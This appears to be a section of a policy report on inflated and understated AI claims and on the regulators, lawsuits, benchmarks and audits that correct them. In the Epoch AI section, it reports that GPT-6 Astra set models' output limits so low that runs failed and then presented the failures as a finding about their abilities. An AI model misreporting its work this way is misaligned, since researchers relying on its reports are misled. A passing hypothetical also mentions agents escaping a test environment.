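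Laws and executive orders also provide no evidence that catastrophic risks have displaced other concerns. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 at the height of the debate, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. That May, the United States adopted the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual deepfakes published without consent. California's SB 53 is limited to catastrophic risk, but the state passed a separate law on companion chatbots in the same year. Grossmann's *Making AI policy* reports that Heonuk Ha found AI bills in Congress clustered around themes such as innovation, security, data governance and healthcare.

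The best support for the argument comes from what government agencies have focused on. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risk dealt with extreme dangers. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In both cases the government chose severe risks over present harms. But it had said before the summit that existing national and international processes were better suited to problems such as bias, so the choice may have been a division of labour. In the United States, the FTC's AI cases have concerned false advertising and other present harms to customers.

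Economic rivalry may be a stronger competitor for governments' attention. *Looking through a policy window* found that advocates of AI ethics had "remarkable success" in getting social and ethical questions discussed in American policy, but that the government added these concerns to a traditional strategy built on economic and geopolitical goals. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* describes opponents of broad federal rules as worried about innovation and international competition. A chapter of the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the AI race.

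None of this evidence shows what governments would have done without the warnings. A legislature that passed one law on deepfakes might have passed two without them. To test this, researchers would need records of how committees and agencies divided their time before and after 2023, and would need to compare them with records from places where extinction risk received less attention.

### The costs of the two errors

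Officials who believe an inflated claim may buy an AI system that does not work, and those who believe a claim that understates AI may prepare too late for a system that does. To weigh these errors, they can use a simple rule. An action that costs *C* and brings a benefit *B* only if the AI works as claimed is worth taking when the chance that the AI works as claimed is greater than *C* ÷ *B*. The amounts below are invented.

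| Decision | Cost | Benefit if the AI works as claimed | Worth doing if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy software to process benefit claims | $10 million | $12.5 million saved | 80% |
| Protect hospitals against AI-assisted cyberattacks | $10 million | $200 million of damage avoided | 5% |

Suppose good evidence puts the chance at 40 percent in both cases. The government should then protect the hospitals but not buy the software. If a company's inflated claim raises officials' estimate to 90 percent, they will still protect the hospitals but will wrongly buy the software. If an underclaim lowers the estimate to 3 percent, they will rightly reject the software but leave the hospitals exposed. Exaggerated claims therefore do the most harm to purchasing decisions, and underclaiming to preparation for unlikely but damaging events.

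The rule doesn't account for who is harmed. A failed purchase wastes public money, but the buyer can sometimes cancel the contract, as some schools did with Evolv's scanners. No government can give Robert Williams back the time he spent under arrest. If officials prepare too late, by contrast, they may not discover the mistake until the damage has happened.

Preparation can also be expensive. Lagarde argues that Europe still suffers from its slow response to the internet and that the risks of underestimating AI are too great to ignore. That is a sound reason to prepare even if rapid progress is uncertain. But Lagarde also urges Europe to remove all barriers to leading the AI revolution and to act "with the mindset that this future will likely come to pass", although a large possible loss does not make an event likely. The likelihood of rapid progress matters because some preparations, such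 as hiring staff to test AI systems, are useful at almost any speed of progress, while a huge investment in data centres pays off only if demand arrives. Removing rules could also remove the checks that stop governments from buying bad systems.

### Do officials discount later warnings?

Repeated exaggeration might make officials ignore a warning that deserves attention. The funding cuts that followed Lighthill's 1973 report on AI are some evidence of this, but governments were rejecting promises of benefits, and they may respond differently to warnings of danger.

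Neither Schiff and Schiff's experiment nor the survey of local officials measured this effect. Recent official documents show no general loss of belief in rapid progress. The White House chapter, published after critics had attacked all three traced claims, says the speed of change "cannot be overstated". The Congressional Research Service removed the discredited case study and kept its other two. This was the right response, because one invented study is not evidence against other people's research.

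Researchers could test for discounting by adapting Schiff and Schiff's method. They would send legislative offices the same well-supported warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks. Some offices would first read about the withdrawn ransomware paper, some would first read about a withdrawn paper on an unrelated subject, and the rest would receive only the warning. The researchers would then ask each office how likely it considers such attacks and offer it a technical briefing. If the offices that read about the ransomware paper were the only ones to give lower estimates or turn down the briefing, past exaggeration about AI would be the likely cause.

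The experiment would also need to record each legislator's party. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes how AI policymaking in American states, which had seemed bipartisan, became more divided. A legislator may therefore reject a warning because the other party supports it, regardless of whether earlier claims proved wrong.

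## Which corrective institutions have worked

An institution can expose an inflated claim and still leave people believing it. MIT disowned the invented study of materials discovery in May 2025, but the European Central Bank's text of Lagarde's speech still cited it fourteen months later. Four tests help to judge the institutions that correct claims about AI:

- Does the institution catch inflated claims, including those nobody complains about?
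- Does the speaker then withdraw or change the claim?
- Does the correction reach the people who heard the original?
- Do this speaker and others make fewer inflated claims afterwards?

The fourth test matters most because preventing an inflated claim removes the need to correct it. It is also the hardest to apply because nobody records the claims a company decided not to make.

### Regulators

The FTC and the SEC are better at stopping claims than at catching them or reaching the people who heard them. A company that settles with either agency usually has to stop making the claim, and breaking a final FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. Counts of the FTC's AI cases differ, but by any count the agency has challenged only a tiny share of the companies that advertise AI. The order against Workado required the company to tell the people it misled, but few orders do.

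Lawyers and consultants often write as if these cases had changed how companies behave. Fleischaker says enforcement has intensified, and the consultancy StoneTurn writes that the SEC is "sending a clear message". Both describe what the regulators did, but neither offers evidence that companies now make fewer false claims. Their firms also sell advice on complying with the rules, which gives them a commercial reason to make enforcement sound threatening.

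StoneTurn advises companies to list every public statement they have made about AI, check each one against technical evidence and have technical staff approve new ones. This advice may do some good, since a company that followed it would catch many inflated claims before publishing them, but StoneTurn gives no figures for how many companies follow it.

Later enforcement cases are a poor guide to whether earlier ones deterred anyone. The SEC charged Presto in January 2025, ten months after it settled with Delphia and Global Predictions, but Presto had made the statements at issue between 2021 and 2023, before those settlements could have deterred it.

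A proper test of whether the SEC's cases deterred inflated AI claims would take a random sample of companies' claims from before and after March 2024, when the SEC announced the first cases, and check them against product tests, staff records and software contracts. If the cases worked, investment advisers' claims should have improved more than those of companies the SEC does not supervise. Counting how often companies mention AI in their filings would not be enough, because mentions could rise as more companies use AI or fall because lawyers had told honest companies to keep quiet. No study of this kind appears to exist for AI claims.

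The penalties look small beside the possible gains. A company that cares only about money will exaggerate if it gains more than the penalty multiplied by the chance that a regulator catches it. Presto, which paid no penalty, raised about $65 million from investors. If only 1 percent of that depended on its false claims, it gained about $650,000, which is more than the $400,000 that Delphia and Global Predictions paid in total. If the chance of getting caught was one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed about $6.5 million to make the exaggeration unprofitable.

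The 1 percent and one-in-ten figures are invented. Besides the penalty, a company pays lawyers and may lose customers. Executives may worry more about prison, which Nate's founder could face if convicted.

The FTC may also have less power in future. In spring 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi threw out a false-advertising order that the agency had issued through in-house proceedings, according to Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026). The case did not concern AI, but the agency also used in-house proceedings against Workado and Cox. The ruling does not free those two companies, because they settled. However, a national advertiser can appeal in any region where it does business, and a company that expects to win on appeal has less reason to settle.

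The FTC could get around the problem by writing specific rules, because it can seek money from companies that break them. The two rules it proposed that spring cover housing fees and subscriptions, so they would not help with most AI claims.

### Private securities suits

Investors can sue without waiting for a regulator. In a securities class action, a few shareholders sue on behalf of everyone who bought a company's shares while an allegedly false statement was keeping the price up. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts these suits using data from a clearinghouse that the firm runs with Stanford Law School.

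| Year | AI-related class actions filed in federal court |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 8 |
| 2022 | 6 |
| 2023 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 |
| 2025 | 16 |
| 2026, first half | 15 |

Cornerstone Research calculates that 2026 is on pace for 30 suits, nearly double the 2025 total, assuming the second half is as busy as the first. That forecast may be too high, because securities class actions of all kinds slowed from 69 in the first quarter to 52 in the second.

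The rise in AI-related suits does not show that companies exaggerate more. More listed companies now depend on AI, and a few law firms specialise in these suits. Four firms filed 12 of the 15 suits in the first half of 2026. The "AI-related" category is also much broader than AI washing. Five of the 15 suits involved data centres, and these may concern construction costs or demand for computing rather than what any AI system can do.

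The 15 AI suits were 13 percent of the main types of securities class action but accounted for 73 percent of the losses, a figure that needs care because two suits made up most of those losses. Cornerstone Research reports two kinds of loss. The larger is the fall in a company's market value from its highest point during the disputed period to just after the period ended. By this measure, losses in the AI suits totaled $1,349 billion, with $1,235 billion from two suits and about $114 billion from the other 13.

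These sums are not damages, and Cornerstone Research warns against using them as a sign of liability. A company's shares may fall because the whole market fell, or because of bad news unrelated to the suit.

The outcomes of the AI suits are harder to determine. Cooley's *Securities class action trends* (2026) reports that settlements grew in number and size in the first half of 2026, and that dismissals fell slightly. Those figures cover all securities class actions, so they don't show whether AI suits succeed more or less often than others. A settlement also doesn't establish that a company's claims about AI were false, since the company may pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

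Securities class actions rarely go to trial. Three reached a jury verdict in the first half of 2026, while there had been at most one trial in any year since 2009. None of the three was about the abilities of an AI system. In one, the jury found Elon Musk liable for false or misleading statements about fake accounts on Twitter.

In July 2026 a federal appeals court refused to let investors sue Boeing as a group, because they had not explained how they would calculate the effect of the company's alleged falsehoods on its share price on any given day. The ruling suggests that investors suing AI companies as a group will have to explain this too. The calculation will be difficult for many AI companies, because their shares rise and fall with expectations for the whole industry.

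In the other ruling, the clothing retailer Gap had warned investors that it might misjudge demand when it allegedly already had. The court held that the warning would not have misled a reasonable investor, because every clothing retailer runs that risk. It distinguished general risks like this from "more discrete, context-dependent, or event-driven risks". If a listed AI company warned that its agents might one day escape a test environment when they had already done so, that risk would probably be closer to the second kind. Investor lawsuits could therefore punish a company for understating a danger as well as for exaggerating what its product can do.

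Private suits tend to miss inflated claims that investors still believe, because lawyers usually sue after a share price falls. Even a successful suit normally ends with a payment to shareholders and no public retraction, so customers and the public may never learn that the claim was wrong.

### The National Advertising Division

American advertisers also police one another through the National Advertising Division, part of the non-profit BBB National Programs. The division hears complaints from competitors and opens some cases itself. Its decisions are not legally binding, as Fleischaker notes, but if a company refuses to cooperate, the division can refer it to the FTC.

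The National Advertising Division's best-known AI case concerned Apple. As Mon recounts in *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*, Apple promoted the iPhone 16, launched in September 2024, with its new AI features, called Apple Intelligence. Its website described them as "available now", although some came only with later software updates and an improved Siri had not arrived at all. During the inquiry, Apple withdrew a video showing the new Siri. In April 2025 the Division recommended that Apple change or drop the phrase "available now". Apple disagreed with part of the decision but agreed to follow it.

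The Division got the claim changed, but not until seven months after the launch. By then, many people had bought the phone, and the decision did not require Apple to contact them.

Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims* describes a second case, in which the Division ruled on safety claims about a Horizon Brands baby monitor with AI features.

| Claim | The Division's concern | Change it recommended |
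|---|---|---|
| The monitor can identify a baby's emotions | Parents might not see the limits on this ability | State the limits clearly and conspicuously |
| It alerts parents when a baby stands or moves, "ensuring their safety by alerting you instantly" | The company had submitted test results, but apparently not the test method, and had not disclosed some technical limits | Stop saying that the monitor can ensure a baby's safety and that parents can "rest easy" |

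The second recommendation deals directly with risk perception, because a parent who believes that a camera ensures a baby's safety may check the cot less often. The company's tests did not support such a strong promise, so the Division did not need to show that the monitor had failed or that a baby had come to harm.

The Division can also act without waiting for a complaint. Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* reports that the Division opened a case on its own initiative against SafelyYou, which sells an AI system for detecting falls in care homes, and closed it in August 2026. SafelyYou had advertised that the system detected falls "with over 99% accuracy" and was "proven to reduce falls".

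Accuracy is a poor measure of a system that looks for rare events. Suppose a resident falls in one of every 1,000 hours of monitoring. A system that never reported a fall would be correct for 99.9 percent of those hours but useless. Care homes need to know what share of falls the system catches and how many of its alarms are false.

Companies often drop a claim before the Division reaches a decision. According to Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *National Advertising Division Updates* (2025), about half of the advertisers in one month dropped some or all of the disputed claims once a case had begun. The Division then treats the claim as if it had recommended dropping it. This corrects the claim quickly and cheaply, but it leaves other advertisers no finding about the evidence to learn from. The figure covers all kinds of products, so the share for AI claims may differ.

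The National Advertising Division (NAD) handles few AI cases. Mon (2026), in *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims*, counts an inquiry into another fall detector, made by Kami Vision, as the Division's fourth on AI in 12 months. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports many challenges to health claims, which also take up the Division's time. Katten's *NAD signals increased scrutiny of AI advertising claims* reports that only one decision in 2025 fully examined both the technical support for an "AI-powered" claim and the message the advertising conveyed.

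The same faults keep appearing in the Division's cases. Fleischaker lists features advertised before they exist, demonstrations that look better than the product, and productivity claims that rest on users' impressions. Microsoft made a claim of the last kind for its Copilot assistant, advertising that up to 75 percent of users said it made them more productive. In 2025 the Division objected that this measured how people felt about their work rather than how much of it they did.

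### METR's trial of coding tools

A randomised trial that METR published the following month showed how large that difference can be. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred the use of AI on each task.

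Before starting, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI.

Besides correcting a common belief, this result cast doubt on the user surveys that many companies had used to support claims about productivity, because even experts turned out to be wrong about whether AI sped up or slowed down their work. The trial did not show that AI slowed programmers in general. The 16 participants knew their projects unusually well, which left less for the AI to contribute, and they used the tools of early 2025.

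METR ran a larger trial later that year and published early results in February 2026. For programmers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a 95 percent interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For new recruits, the reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. The first trial had found a slowdown. Both new estimates are speedups, although neither interval rules out a slowdown.

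METR thought the new figures probably understated the benefit. Some programmers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. The trial therefore lost some of the people and tasks that AI helped most, and METR decided to change the design.

The first finding was therefore out of date within about seven months of publication. Anyone who still cites the 19 percent slowdown as a fact about "AI coding tools" is underclaiming, as did the papers Bowman criticised for citing old failures. The gap between how fast people thought they worked and their measured speed is a more lasting lesson, because faster tools do not make people better at judging their own speed.

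### ARC Prize's two scores

Benchmark scores are quicker to check than productivity, but they depend on the software around the model. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 70.3 percent in another. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions, so a model must work out the rules and the goal. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, scores models on how few actions they need compared with people.

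The two setups differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup is the same for every company and lets the model keep only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features that the company designed for its own model. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

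OpenAI had pressed for this change in July. The company reported in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official setup and 38.3 percent with the two features turned on. It argued that the official figure understated what customers would get, because its products use both features. ARC Prize replied that a single standard setup kept comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

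Both arguments were sound, and by September ARC Prize had accommodated both. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the foundation ran the model in each setup, published both scores and promised to label them on its leaderboard from then on. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores for the later models.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
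| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | Not given by Faisal |

Neither figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is inflated by itself. Someone who plans to use the model with OpenAI's own software can reasonably look at the 100 percent figure. But comparing it with Fable 5.2's 81.2 percent would lead a reader to conclude wrongly that OpenAI's model was better at the test, when Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points under equal conditions.

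The comparison with people also depends on which human figure is reported. ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public ones. Both can be true, because somebody may be able to solve each game even if a typical person does not finish them all efficiently. A reader who knew only the first figure would think that a model scoring 62.7 percent was well below an ordinary person.

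This correction had an advantage over those of regulators and courts because it came out on the same day as the claim. On September 3, an article on the launch in the trade publication Research & Development World already gave both numbers in its opening lines (Buntz, 2026). It is unknown how many general readers saw both.

Some of the coverage went too far in the other direction. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the score to the harness, the software around the model. But that software, an adapter, cannot play the games. It preserved reasoning that the model had produced, so the score came from both. The article had better grounds for objecting that OpenAI had declared the start of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) because of the 99.9 percent score. ARC Prize calls the result a milestone but says that mastering the benchmark is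 not proof of AGI, since its games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world does not.

ARC Prize's numbers also have weaknesses. The foundation reports a single run for each setting instead of an average, so readers cannot tell how much a score would vary. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent with a low level of reasoning and 35.2 percent with none, an odd order that may be due to chance. ARC Prize's published testing policy also limits each run to $10,000, but its reported costs for GPT-6 Astra ranged from about $17,000 to $50,000, so either the foundation made exceptions or the policy is out of date.

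### Epoch AI's test on its own work

High benchmark scores can suggest that a model is ready to do a job. Epoch AI tested this by giving models tasks from its own office, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which graders checked each result against a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

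The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65 percent of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. The researchers would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who published that report unchecked would have understated what the models could do.

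In November Hong repeated the test with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The work test thus revealed a difference that the benchmarks had not. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65 to 82 percent in less than a month, so such findings go out of date quickly.

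The finding that no model met the employee standard in November depends partly on how Epoch AI chooses tasks. Before the October report, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will always fail most of those that remain. In November, models failed the tasks Epoch AI had not yet been able to automate. A headline saying that AI "can't do real work" would leave out the one success.

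### Who pays the testers, and what they can see

Testers need money and access to models, and AI companies can supply both, which can create a conflict of interest. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, far more than any earlier model. Only then did Epoch AI, which had built FrontierMath, disclose that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems for it had not known this. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, and said that it was withholding a set of problems from OpenAI for independent checks.

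In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10 percent. OpenAI's figure of 25 percent could still have been accurate, because it came from an earlier version tested with more computing power. But customers could not buy that version. Epoch AI published a result unwelcome to OpenAI, its funder, which is better evidence of independence than a promise would have been.

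ARC Prize also takes money from the companies it tests. When it launched its verification programme, it announced that five AI laboratories were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3. Under its policy, sponsors get no special access to the hidden games and cannot delay a result, and staff with a stake in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it. ARC Prize publishes the results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release.

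ARC Prize's protections are sensible, but outsiders can check only some of them. It has to send its hidden games to the companies' computers, so it relies on agreements that the companies will not keep the games, and it admits that some could leak over time. It announced that a panel of academics would "audit" its verification process, but according to its policy the panel gives "a high-level review" and does not examine every result, which is less than many readers would expect from an audit.

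METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free use of their models. That removes one conflict of interest, but companies still decide whether outsiders may test a model before release, for how long and with which safeguards turned off. If a company withheld a model that had done badly in its own tests, no independent tester could contradict the company's public claims about it.

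### Audits required by law

A law can require companies to accept outside scrutiny they would prefer to avoid. Illinois SB 315, adopted in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require this.

An auditor with access to internal records could catch inflated claims that outside readers cannot. If a company published three reassuring safety tests and left out a fourth that went badly, readers would not know, but an auditor could compare the tests the company ran with those it published. Audits could also help enforce California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because prosecutors cannot act on a contradiction between public statements and internal evidence until they learn of it.

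Nobody can yet say whether this will work, because the first audits are more than a year away. Much depends on who chooses and pays the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this in a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less.

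The trial suggests that audits can work if they are well designed, but that ordinary ones may not. Judging whether a model is safe is also harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and auditors of AI have no instrument that everyone trusts. An annual audit may describe a model that the company has already replaced. Audits would do nothing about forecasts, and they would correct public beliefs only if the findings were published in a form people could understand.

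### Verdicts

The table also covers the institutions from earlier sections: press offices that agreed to cautious wording, universities that disowned studies, and conferences that could adopt stricter rules.

| Institution | Catches the claim? | Gets it corrected? | Reaches those who heard it? | Changes later claims? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and SEC | A small share | Yes, for the companies charged | Rarely | Unknown | Strong on correction, very weak on deterrence |
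| Private securities suits | Mostly after shares fall | Seldom; they pay shareholders instead | Shareholders at most | Unknown | Strong on the number of suits, weak on their effects |
| National Advertising Division | A few AI cases a year | Usually | Rarely, and often late | Unknown | Moderate, from individual decisions |
| ARC Prize | Yes, for scores on its own benchmark | It publishes a second score beside the first | Readers of the trade press, at least | Both scores now appear for leading models; effect on companies' own claims unknown | Moderate, from one benchmark |
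| METR and Epoch AI | Yes, for the few claims they test | They can publish a better figure but cannot make a company use it | Unknown | Unknown | Strong for the models tested, but out of date within months |
| University and journal press offices | Yes, before publication | Yes, if the press officer and scientist agree | Partly, through the news | Perhaps; overstatement fell after the 2014 study | Moderate, and only for health research |
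| Universities that disown studies | Only after serious doubts arise | Yes | Partly; one of two official users corrected its text | Unknown | Weak, from two cases |
| Stricter conference rules | Not yet tried | Not yet tried | Not yet tried | Not yet tried | None for AI papers |
| Audits required by Illinois | From 2028 | Unknown | Depends on what becomes public | Unknown | None for AI; one encouraging trial on pollution |
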